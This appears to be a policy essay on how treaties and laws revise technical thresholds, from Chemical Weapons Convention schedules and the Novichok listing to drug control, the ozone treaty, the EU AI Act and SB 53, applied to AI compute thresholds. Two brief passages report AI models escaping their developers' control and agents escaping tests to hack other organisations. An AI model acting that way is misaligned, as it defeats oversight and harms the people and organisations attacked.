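Schedule 1, the strictest, contains chemicals such as the nerve agent sarin that have served as weapons and have little or no peaceful use. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Chemicals*, a chemical may also belong there because its structure closely resembles a listed chemical's and it probably has similar properties. Schedule 2 covers other chemicals that pose a significant risk, including ingredients for Schedule 1 chemicals. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as chloropicrin, a soil fumigant that armies once used as a poison gas.

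The schedules have quantity thresholds. According to the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025), a site must declare its Schedule 2 chemicals if in one year it handled more than 1 kg of the most tightly controlled ones, 100 kg of the other toxic ones or 1 tonne of the ingredients. The OPCW can inspect sites that handled more than ten times those amounts. An AI agreement could copy this design, for example by making developers report models above 10^25 operations and admit inspectors for those above 10^26.

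The ban on chemical weapons is much wider than the schedules. *Advice from the Scientific Advisory Board*, by Timperley, Forman and colleagues, quotes the Convention's definition, which covers all toxic chemicals and their ingredients "except where intended for purposes not prohibited by the Convention". The types and quantities must also fit those purposes. This is called the general purpose criterion. Chlorine, for instance, is not on any schedule, and a waterworks may buy it by the tonne, but a bomb filled with chlorine is a chemical weapon.

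An out-of-date schedule therefore leaves some chemicals out of declarations and inspections, but the ban still covers them. A compute threshold in an agreement to forgo certain AI systems would not be backed by a broader ban like this unless the drafters added one.

### How a state changes a schedule

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets out the steps:

1. Any member state sends the proposed text to the Director-General, who passes it to all the others.
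2. Within 60 days the Director-General evaluates what the change would mean for the Convention and how it operates.
3. Within 90 days the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends that all states adopt or reject the proposal.
4. States then have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands.
5. If a state objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session.
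6. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses another period.

The objection period and the wait before a change takes effect total 270 days, so a proposal would normally need about nine months even if the Director-General and Council dealt with it at once. If the Council used its full 90 days, the total would be 360, because the Director-General's 60 days run at the same time, judging by the one case so far. An objection adds a wait for the Conference, which meets once a year. The Conference can vote if it has to, according to CBW Events (2019), a series of reports on the treaty's meetings, so one state can delay a change but cannot block it alone.

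This short procedure is easier than an ordinary amendment to the Convention, which needs a special conference at which no state votes against it and then ratification by every state that voted in favour. The short procedure is only for administrative or technical matters, but every change to the schedules goes through it. The drafters thus settled in advance that listing a chemical is a technical question, so later governments did not have to argue about it. Without a similar rule, the parties to an AI treaty might have that argument every time somebody wanted to move a threshold.

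Nine months is still slow for AI. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a threshold set to match that capability would be 2.2 times too high after 270 days and 2.8 times too high after 360.

### The Novichok case

In March 2018, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a class of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. OPCW experts confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was not on any schedule. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June killed one person.

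| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Director-General | Asked the board about new nerve agents |
| 3 July 2018 | The board | Reported |
| 16 October 2018 | United States, Canada and the Netherlands | Proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1 |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia | Proposed adding five other groups |
| 14 January 2019 | Executive Council | Recommended the joint proposal |
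| 25 February 2019 | Executive Council | Failed to agree on Russia's proposal |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia and Burundi | Objected to the two outcomes |
| 24 September 2019 | Russia | Submitted a modified proposal |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference | Adopted both proposals |
| 10 December 2019 | Director-General | Notified states, which started the 180 days |
| 7 June 2020 | | The changes took effect |

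The board had known about these chemicals for years. *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use* recounts that the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov described them in memoirs published in 2008 and that the board discussed them in 2011. No state proposed a change to the schedules until after the attack.

The board answered the Director-General's 2018 request within about two months. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019), the board started from the chemicals it had reviewed in 2011, searched public sources, journals and patents, and identified the relevant families. It found no established peaceful use for any of them, but it also found no experimental data for some of the structures and had almost no information on how toxic they were. Most of its recommendations concerned practical matters such as detecting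 the chemicals, protecting inspectors and preparing reference samples. Its only recommendation on the schedules was to consider whether a change was warranted.

States wrote the proposals. The joint one described two families of chemicals, each with a common molecular skeleton and parts that can vary. Since most of the variable parts can be carbon chains of up to ten atoms, each family includes thousands of chemicals. Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) reproduces the text, which gives one example from each family, neither with a known number in the standard chemical registry. States were therefore listing many chemicals that probably nobody had ever made. Listing whole families prevents a weapons designer from evading the list by adding a carbon atom.

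Russia's proposal contained two single chemicals, three families and a group of 14 chemicals. The Council could not agree whether the 14 met the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the Council's recommendation of the joint proposal, 85 days after the Council made it. Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal.

Several states, including Syria, suggested that the board work out a compromise. The secretariat replied that only member states could make such proposals. The four governments held consultations instead, with the secretariat taking part, and Russia's final text left out the 14 disputed chemicals. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed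 its position on the joint proposal once states accepted the Russian one.

The change took effect 600 days after it was first proposed, about eight months later than it would have without objections. Canada, one of the sponsors, gives February 2021 as the date the changes came into force there, so national law may have taken even longer to change.

### How much the board contributed

The board identified the families and found that listing them would probably not interfere with peaceful work. The secretariat briefed delegates on the chemistry. But governments made the decisions. Three proposed a change, and all the member states accepted it.

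It is hard to say whether the proposals would have come without the board's report. The United States and its partners had their own experts and a strong political motive. Seven years passed between the board's first discussion and the attack, which suggests that scientific awareness alone was not enough to prompt them. But the board's members came from many countries, including Russia, so its report gave governments a common starting point while they were accusing one another of lying.

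The scientific board had no right to propose changes, which mattered most in spring 2019, when governments were deadlocked and some wanted the scientists to suggest a way out. If the board could have submitted its own text, it might have separated the disputed chemicals from the rest several months earlier, but it might also have lost the trust of whichever side disliked the result.

The bargain that ended the deadlock would be difficult to repeat with a compute threshold. Russia and the three sponsors could each have their chemicals listed because adding one family does not remove another. But if one state wants a threshold of 10^25 operations and another wants 10^26, they would have to compromise on a single figure, perhaps 3 × 10^25, which might suit neither state's aim. Capability thresholds are more like the schedules, because an agreement could include both one state's threshold on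 help with biological weapons and another's on cyberattacks.

### Sorting 60 irritants

Another task came closer to what an AI panel might do. The Convention lets police use tear gas and similar irritants but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare, and states must declare which ones they hold. It defines these irritants by their effects, which must start quickly and disappear soon after exposure ends. In June 2013 the Director-General asked the board which chemicals met this definition.

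The board reviewed 59 chemicals, including the 14 that states had already declared, and found that 17 qualified. The secretariat sent the list to member states in May 2014, eleven months after the request. In 2017 the board checked the newer literature and left the list of 17 unchanged. It also reviewed a sixtieth chemical, the main irritant in black pepper, which did not qualify.

The OPCW's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2017) explains that three of the 14 declared chemicals failed the test because they were too likely to kill or cause permanent harm. One was Adamsite, an arsenic compound. The board had already said in 1999 that it should no longer be used as a riot control agent.

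The secretariat accepted the advice and passed it on, but states did not have to follow it. The Director-General encouraged them to consider the list when they reviewed their policies. The process probably went so smoothly because the advice was not binding.

The board could do all this without recommending a change to the treaty because governments had already written the definition and the scientists only had to apply it. Similarly, if governments defined a dangerous AI system by what it can do, an AI panel could publish a list every few months of which models met the definition, which did not, and which it was unsure about. Nobody would have to propose a new threshold each time, although governments would still have to decide the consequences for models that met the definition.

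The review also shows how much a test's result depends on its conditions. Timperley and colleagues explain that the board assumed people would be exposed to the irritant outdoors, at low concentration, and could walk away. The same chemical in a closed room might do lasting damage. For many of the chemicals, the board also lacked good human data and had to rely on animal experiments. An AI panel would likewise have to state its assumptions, such as which tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on.

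### Mixtures and very small amounts

The Convention also needed a rule for mixtures. Suppose a factory handles 20 tonnes a year of a liquid containing 1% of a Schedule 2 chemical. That amounts to 200 kg of the chemical, twice its declaration threshold of 100 kg, but extracting it might be impractical. Under the Convention, states should require declarations where the ease of recovery and the total weight pose a risk. Chemists can measure both, but governments have to judge how much risk is too much.

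Governments took a long time to make that judgement. The OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* (1999) dealt with the question in July 1999. The Conference adopted limits for the toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 more than ten years later, in December 2009, in the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009), and told states to apply them as soon as practicable. Applying them had still not become routine by July 2025, when the secretariat asked states whether they had done so in the OPCW's *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025). It is not clear how much the board's advice influenced the limits. An AI agreement that leaves technical details for later risks similar delays.

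An exception for saxitoxin is much narrower. This shellfish poison is on Schedule 1, but laboratories need tiny amounts of it for medical tests. American importers must normally give the government 45 days' notice before bringing in a Schedule 1 chemical. For 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use, three days is enough, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. Part 712*). The board's part in this exception is also unclear, but it is a useful model because it removes a burden from harmless work without raising the threshold for everybody. An AI agreement could similarly give safety researchers a quicker procedure for small experiments on a controlled model.

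### Advice that stalled

Other advice has led to little change. In 2018 the board advised on Schedule 3 chemicals that industry makes in large volumes, but by June 2019 states had discussed no proposals in response. The board also reads "produced by synthesis" broadly, in a way that would bring more biological manufacturing under the declaration rules. This reading had been on the agenda of governments' industry discussions since 2015. By 2019 governments had considered it at length, but the secretariat was still seeking consensus on the board's recommendations.

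Another example is chemicals that act on the central nervous system and can make people unconscious or stop them breathing. In its 2023 report to the OPCW, the board noted that a 2021 decision by the Conference dealt with these chemicals but added none to the schedules, and it recommended considering a working group on the subject. A year later, the board still listed the subject as a topic for a future group and repeated its request for a workshop on the nerve agents added in 2019 (OPCW, 2024).

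There are few cases, but they seem to follow a pattern. States acted on advice when it bound nobody, as with the irritants, or when it cost industry almost nothing, as with the nerve agents in the 2018 proposals, for which the secretariat had found no commercial use. They delayed acting on advice that might have brought more factories under inspection. A revised AI threshold would usually be costly to industry, because the models it covered would be among their developers' most valuable products.

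### The board's own work on AI

The board has taken an interest in AI because of how it could affect the Convention. In June 2022 it helped organise a workshop on AI-assisted chemistry in The Hague. In its 2023 report it warned that AI could help people design unscheduled toxic chemicals, and find ways to make them, more quickly and easily. It also expected benefits, such as better verification and new treatments for victims. In 2024 it recommended that the secretariat hire or borrow AI specialists.

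The organisation has since held its own events, including a four-day workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Chinese government in Shanghai in June 2025 (CBW Magazine, 2025). The board's working group on AI produced a report in March 2026.

If AI speeds up the design of poisons, a list of individual chemicals will lose some of its value. A designer with a good model might produce hundreds of new candidates in the 600 days it took states to list the Novichoks. Listing whole families of chemicals would help where the new poisons resembled old ones. For the rest, states would have to rely on the general purpose criterion.

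### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A chemical's toxicity does not change, although its effect depends on the dose and how people are exposed. Two competent laboratories testing the same sample should get similar results. An AI model, however, can become more dangerous after its original training through new software tools, more time to reason or further training, so a panel's correct assessment could be wrong within months.

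A chemical is also easier to identify than an AI model. Inspectors can establish which chemical they have by comparing a sample with reference data, but it is less clear whether a model is still the same model after another week of training. Listing families of models, as the chemical lists do with chemicals, could partly solve this. A rule could define a family as an original model and everything developers build from it by further training, so that a small alteration would not take a model off the list. The rule would work less well for a new model trained from scratch to imitate the old one's answers.

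Access to AI models also differs from access to chemicals. A laboratory that lacks a chemical can sometimes make it, subject to strict rules for anything on Schedule 1, but outsiders cannot recreate a leading closed model and have to ask the developer for access.

However, the difference in evidence is smaller than it first appears. When the board gave its advice, it had almost no toxicity data on some of the new nerve agents. In 2023 it was still asking states for basic information on the agents they had listed, including their toxicity, detection and medical treatment. It urged governments to share what they knew without helping anyone build weapons. AI panels have much the same problem getting information from developers.

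States could list the nerve agents despite these gaps because the criteria for Schedule 1 allow a chemical to be listed without full test results if it closely resembles a known weapon. An AI agreement could include a similar rule. A new model would count as dangerous until tests showed otherwise if it used similar methods to a known dangerous model and had at least as much training. The developer would then bear the consequences of missing data. Resemblance is a less reliable guide to danger for models than for chemicals, though, so the rule would catch some harmless models.

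### What could play the part of the general purpose criterion

In an agreement to forgo certain AI systems, the equivalent would be a ban that applied whatever the thresholds said. A clause might read:

No party may build, keep or use an AI system that can do X, however much computation went into training it. The thresholds in the annex determine only which systems a party must declare and open to inspection.

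Revising a threshold would then be less urgent. If a new training method let a developer reach X with a tenth of the computation, the resulting system would still be illegal, just as a Novichok was illegal as a weapon before 2020. Inspections would have a gap until states lowered the threshold, but no party could claim that the gap allowed it to build the system.

The closest thing in current law is the European Commission's power to designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. But a developer has no extra duties until the Commission designates its model, while a general ban would apply from the start.

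The chemical criterion depends on purpose, which is a problem for AI. A company that buys chlorine knows whether it wants to clean water or fill shells, but the developer of a general-purpose model may want only a useful product and still end up with a system that can do X. A ban based on intention would miss the accidents that such an agreement should prevent. The clause above therefore refers to what a system can do, although that brings back the difficulties of measuring capability.

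The other half of the criterion, that types and quantities must fit the stated purpose, carries over better to AI. Suppose a company says it is training a model to forecast the weather, but plans to use 10^27 operations and a large collection of papers on virology. Inspectors could challenge this before the model existed. An AI panel could help them by publishing the usual range of computation and data for common kinds of specialised model. The OPCW's board did something similar with Adamsite in 1999, when it said that any country keeping the chemical for riot control should hold no more than a few tonnes, and none of it in weaponised form. An AI panel could do much less for a general-purpose assistant, whose stated purpose would justify almost any amount of computation or data.

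A ban on capabilities might also be unfair to a developer who broke it without knowing. The agreement could require tests at set points during training. If a developer ran them properly, and stopped and reported as soon as a banned capability appeared, the agreement could treat the developer as having complied. The developer would still have to give up the system.

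## Other ways to turn a proposal into a binding change

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a state can propose a change to the schedules, and a single objection sends the proposal to a vote. Other treaties and laws give scientists a larger role or make it harder for governments to delay a change.

### Drug control

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs sorts drugs into four schedules. The World Health Organization recommends where a drug belongs, on the advice of an expert committee, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, votes on the recommendation. The commission may accept or reject it but may not substitute its own. Acceptance requires a simple majority of those voting. A 1971 treaty covering drugs such as LSD requires votes in favor from two-thirds of the commission's members, or 36 states.

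The scientists can therefore delay a change as well as suggest one. In 2015 China asked the commission to control ketamine, an anaesthetic that some people take recreationally. The WHO's committee had advised against this because many hospitals in poor countries depend on ketamine for surgery, and the commission postponed its decision.

In January 2019 the WHO sent the commission six recommendations on cannabis. One was to take cannabis off Schedule IV, the list for especially dangerous drugs, where it had been alongside heroin since 1961. Cannabis would stay on Schedule I, which also carries strict controls. The commission postponed the vote twice, then approved this change on 2 December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with Ukraine abstaining. None of the other five passed. One, to exempt cannabidiol products containing almost none of the intoxicating ingredient of cannabis, won only six votes.

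This was an unusually poor result for the WHO. The commission accepts most recommendations to control new drugs, and in March 2025 it accepted all six before it. Nearly all governments already had a settled policy on cannabis, which few have on a new synthetic opioid. A vote on revising an AI threshold would be more like the cannabis vote, because companies and regulators would already have planned around the old figure.

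The delay would also matter more for AI than for cannabis, which did not change in the 22 months between the recommendations and the vote. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 8 months, a threshold meant to hold capability constant should fall to about a seventh of its old value in that time.

### The ozone treaty

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already lists without having to ratify the change. Expert panels, which include people from industry, assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Any party can then propose an adjustment, at least six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote, provided that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed countries voting. The new limit binds every party, and a country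 that cannot accept it has to leave the treaty.

In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer, by the end of the century. In June 1990, after the panels' first assessments, they decided to stop using them by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries.

The 1990 adjustment took effect 251 days after the parties adopted it. At the same meeting, they added chemicals that the treaty had not covered, which required an ordinary amendment. That amendment took more than two years to come into force and bound only the states that ratified it.

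The parties made adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, each time by consensus. The option of a two-thirds vote may still have helped, because a country that held out knew it could be outvoted. It is harder to say how often the parties accepted scientific advice, because the panels set out options and their consequences instead of recommending a limit. Their advice was close to a conditional finding, and governments repeatedly tightened the limits based on it.

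An AI agreement could make the same distinction between changing a number and adding something new. Parties could lower a compute threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 by adjustment, but would need a full amendment to add a limit on perplexity.

The majority a treaty requires can matter as much as the quality of the advice. The cannabis recommendation won 52% of the votes cast, so it would have failed under the ozone treaty's rule.

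### How the EU can change its threshold

In the EU, the European Commission can set a new threshold for AI models by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. An objection requires a majority of all members of the Parliament, 361 of 720, or at least 20 of the 27 governments in the Council, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

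Parliament and the Council rarely use their power to block a delegated act, even when experts object. In 2022 the Commission used one to label some investments in gas and nuclear power as sustainable, although its own expert group on sustainable finance had criticised the plan. Blocking the act in Parliament required 353 votes, but only 278 members voted to block it, with 328 against and 33 abstaining, so it took effect. A rule like this helps whoever drafts the proposal, which in the EU is the Commission rather than its scientists.

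Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission therefore has a duty as well as a power to amend the threshold, but it judges for itself when an amendment is necessary.

The paragraph also leaves unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. A threshold that reflects the state of the art has to rise with the leading models, yet better algorithms, one of the paragraph's examples of progress, are the usual reason for lowering a threshold. The Commission could use the same sentence to justify raising the threshold to 10^26 or lowering it to 10^24.

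### What the EU scientific panel can do

The European Commission appointed the 60 members of the EU scientific panel on 1 June 2026 for two years. It lists the measurement of computation among their fields of expertise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Yoshua Bengio is a member, which gives him a place on a third official body concerned with AI thresholds.

The panel's clearest power is to issue a "qualified alert" about an individual model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it can do so by simple majority if it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission can then investigate the model or designate it. The panel can also request a developer's documents if one-third of its members (20 people) agree,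 but the AI Office may refuse the request.

The panel also advises on how to classify and test models. Advising that the 10^25 threshold no longer captures the right models would be part of this role. However, the Act gives the panel no right to propose a new threshold, and the Commission does not have to reply to such advice or give reasons for rejecting it.

So far the panel has worked mainly on urgent incidents. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control, whether people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. It then contributed to the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, it began planning work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, the European Commission reports. The threshold was not on that list, but any member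 could suggest it, because the AI Office invited members to propose further topics.

### An update that has not come

The Commission has known for some time that people wanted a new threshold. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that it would brief member states on its plans for the threshold in September, and that it preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. In October, before the Commission had a panel, its research service published an outside study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The study proposed a procedure for reviewing the threshold regularly, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

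*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will rely more on designation to catch dangerous smaller models, so it would be safer to settle the criteria first.

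In April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, despite pressure from experts and governments. Bertuzzi saw this as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies. Predictability is a fair concern, since a developer may plan a training run many months ahead. But a published timetable for reviews would give companies more certainty than an outdated figure that the Commission might change at any time.

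There was still no sign of a new figure by the end of November. The Commission may be less willing to set one since the summer, when AI agents escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, because raising the threshold now would look like relaxing the rules after an accident. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners were also undecided about whether to regulate AI further, given the possible costs if other countries did not follow.

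The EU therefore has the fastest legal procedure described here but has not used it. The EU is slow to decide to propose a change, and no rule about objections can speed up that decision.

### California's yearly recommendations

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but California has no deadline for deciding whether to adopt them.

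The section lists what the department has to consider:

- thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a preference for matching a federal definition where that suits the purposes of the state law
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply to them
- how simple the definition is to apply
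- whether outsiders can verify who is covered

The last three favour a compute threshold over a capability threshold. Nothing on the list directly addresses how dangerous a model is, although the department must serve the law's general purpose of managing catastrophic risk. The department could easily recommend a figure that is simple to apply but out of date.

The department also cannot make any changes itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers replaced this power with the yearly recommendations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* confirms that the legislature has to adopt any update. Lawmakers thus kept control of which companies the law covers, but updates take longer. Most new laws in California take effect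 on the first of January after they pass, so a recommendation from January 2027 would normally not change the law before January 2028.

No one knows yet how often the legislature will follow the advice. As of August 2026, California's register of official reports showed no filing in its entry for *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The entry lists a due date for every year until 2039, so the subject will at least come before lawmakers every year, whereas the EU has no such date.

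### Calls for an international body

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by the President of the European Commission and by leaders and ministers from 20 countries. It calls for tighter control of frontier AI and says UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

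Convening states is a modest power, but it would fill a gap, because no government today has a duty to call a meeting when a model is found to be able to break into a well-defended network. The call does not explain who would set the thresholds, who would announce that a model had crossed one or what states should do once they met. If the institution relied on developers' own thresholds, a company could delay a meeting by rewriting its threshold. If states wrote the thresholds, they would need a way to revise them, and a meeting called because of a new capability would be a natural time to do it.

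*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's presidency of the G20, so the United Kingdom may favour a different route rather than reject the idea.

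Canada signed the call and also has its own plan. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 countries on 22 September. The board would evaluate AI models before their release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The prime minister, Mark Carney, has compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. On 3 December Solomon said that something had to be in place very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The Canadian government has not said who would set the board's thresholds or whether its verdicts would be binding.

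The Financial Stability Board has no founding treaty and cannot force its members to act, but every year it names about 30 banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. It chooses them by applying a published formula to each bank's size, complexity and links to other banks, and national regulators then make the listed banks hold more capital. An AI board could publish a similar yearly list of the most capable models and leave each government to apply its own rules to them. This would not require a treaty, which would take several years to negotiate.

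The comparison is weak because banks already have to give regulators the figures that go into the formula, while an AI board would have no such figures unless its members first passed laws to obtain them. A voluntary list also suits bank supervision better than an agreement to forgo certain AI systems. A government that ignores the bank list mostly endangers its own banks and their partners, but one that ignored a limit on AI could gain an advantage over everyone who kept to it.

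### Draft treaties

Researchers have drafted several treaties that would ban or restrict the largest training runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), describes proposals with a second, higher threshold, above which only an international laboratory could build models. One sets it at 10^23 operations and another at 10^24.

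Both figures are already far below the computation used to train current models. Even Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, could have been built only by the international laboratory under either draft. States that wanted to adopt one of these drafts now would have to revise its threshold before signing.

Scientists at a joint laboratory would know what the largest models could do, so a panel would no longer depend on companies for that evidence. But raising the threshold would move some of the laboratory's work to private developers. If the same scientists advised on the threshold, they would have a reason to keep it low.

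The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, published a fuller text in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes many of its figures as guesses that need further study, and would let a technical body revise thresholds. It also suggests that the agreement itself might leave such figures out, following the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settles the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

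Keeping numbers out of the main text would make them easier to change. But a compute limit defines what a country has promised, unlike the details of nuclear inspections, which determine how inspectors check a promise. A parliament might reasonably refuse to ratify an agreement that let officials decide later what the country had given up. An agreement would be easier to accept if its main text contained the aim, a starting figure and a limit on how far the technical body could change that figure.

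The drafts give less detail on how anyone would choose the new figure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute thresholds and doubts that tests could serve as the main threshold, because tests cannot cover every risk. It points to the EU's delegated acts as a way to keep a threshold current, but concedes that this does not settle how an expert panel would choose the number. A drafter could fill this gap by writing the threshold's aim and the method for setting it into the agreement, so that the technical body would only have to supply new measurements.

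### American opposition

The United States opposes international control of AI. On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). American diplomats had made the same sovereignty argument against the UN Panel. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation. Trump has also dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax".

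A good revision procedure would partly address the concern about innovation, because regular reviews could exempt harmless models from unnecessary requirements. Virkkunen argues more broadly that innovation depends on public trust and that sensible regulation builds that trust. Neither argument would persuade a government that thinks the danger is imaginary.

The sovereignty argument has little force against a panel that only gives advice, but it is a serious objection to a rule that could bind the United States to a limit without its agreement. The United States has accepted such a rule before. In 1988 the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve the Montreal Protocol, which allowed other countries to outvote the United States on tighter limits. But American CFC makers expected to sell substitutes, which AI developers don't have.

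### Three designs for AI

States that agreed on AI thresholds could limit a scientific panel to giving advice, put its proposals to a vote, or let them take effect unless enough states object. The table shows roughly how long each option would take, based on the closest existing example. The last column shows the factor by which a threshold meant to hold capability constant would become too high in that time, again assuming a halving time of 8 months.

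| Design | Closest example | Who can stop a change | Time to take effect | Times too high by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | California's yearly recommendations | The legislature, by doing nothing | At least a year | 2.8 or more |
| States must vote | An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol | Just over a third of the states voting | About 14 months | 3.4 |
| Takes effect unless blocked | An EU delegated act | Most of the Parliament, or 20 of 27 governments | 3 to 6 months | 1.3 to 1.7 |

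The times start at the formal proposal, so they leave out the months of work before it. The 14 months are the six months' notice that the ozone treaty requires plus the 251 days that the 1990 adjustment took.

Limiting the panel to advice leaves governments the most control. It needs no new treaty, and states that distrust the panel lose nothing by letting it advise them. But governments can ignore the advice without saying so. California sets a yearly deadline for advice, and a second deadline could require lawmakers to answer it. This design suits national laws and voluntary schemes, in which a country that reacts late mainly harms itself. It is too weak for an agreement to forgo certain systems, because the parties could lawfully keep building those systems while ignoring the advice.

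A vote obliges states to respond to a proposal and gives the losing side a hearing. States would probably accept a limit more readily if they had voted on it, which matters because they must enforce it against their own companies. But states can also postpone a vote, as they did with cannabis, so the agreement should fix the date in advance and hold the meeting online if necessary. If the panel could make its proposal 60 days before the vote and the result took effect 60 days after it, the process would last four months and the threshold would be only 1.4 times too high. Much of the ozone treaty's slowness comes from waiting periods that its drafters chose and that a vote does not require.

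The third design mainly changes the effect of a state's silence. Imagine an agreement with 60 parties, of which 30 support a lower threshold, 16 oppose it and 14 say nothing. If adoption required two-thirds of all parties, the proposal would need 40 votes and fail. If it took effect unless a third of the parties objected, it would pass, because the 16 opponents would fall short of the 20 objections needed to block it. However, silence is often a poor sign of consent. Many governments have nobody who can judge a compute threshold, and they might stay silent because they did not understand what burdens the new figure would place on them.

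When opposition is strong, this design also speeds up change less than it appears to. In the cannabis vote, 25 of the 53 states voted against the recommendation. It won a simple majority, but it would have failed under a rule that let a third of the members block a change.

Some treaties let a state exempt itself from a change by objecting, while the change binds everyone else. Such exemptions would be a mistake in an agreement to forgo certain AI systems, since each party gives them up on the understanding that the others will too. An exemption for one leading AI power could lead the rest to leave. Objections should either count towards blocking the change for all parties or have no effect.

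The best compromise may be to treat lower and higher thresholds differently. If a limit falls too far, developers lose money and time until states correct it. If it stays too high, somebody may build the system that the agreement was meant to prevent, and a later correction may not help. A clause could read:

The scientific panel may propose, at most twice a year, to lower the compute threshold by up to half. The lower figure takes effect after 120 days unless a third of the parties object in writing with reasons. If they do, the parties vote within 60 days, and a two-thirds majority of those voting decides. Any increase needs the same majority. A party may keep and use a model it trained lawfully before a reduction, but may not train it further without the parties' permission.

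Halving the threshold twice a year would lower it to a quarter, slightly faster than a halving time of 8 months requires. The panel could therefore keep up with ordinary progress, but it could not suddenly cut the threshold to a hundredth and shut down an industry. A larger reduction would need a vote, which might be too slow if a new training method made dangerous systems much cheaper to build.

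States with large AI industries would still have reason to refuse the clause, because it lets the limit tighten without their explicit approval and makes loosening it hard. They might accept a three-year trial, after which the panel's right to make such proposals would lapse unless two-thirds of the parties renewed it. By then they would have seen up to six proposals and could judge whether the panel had used its power sensibly.
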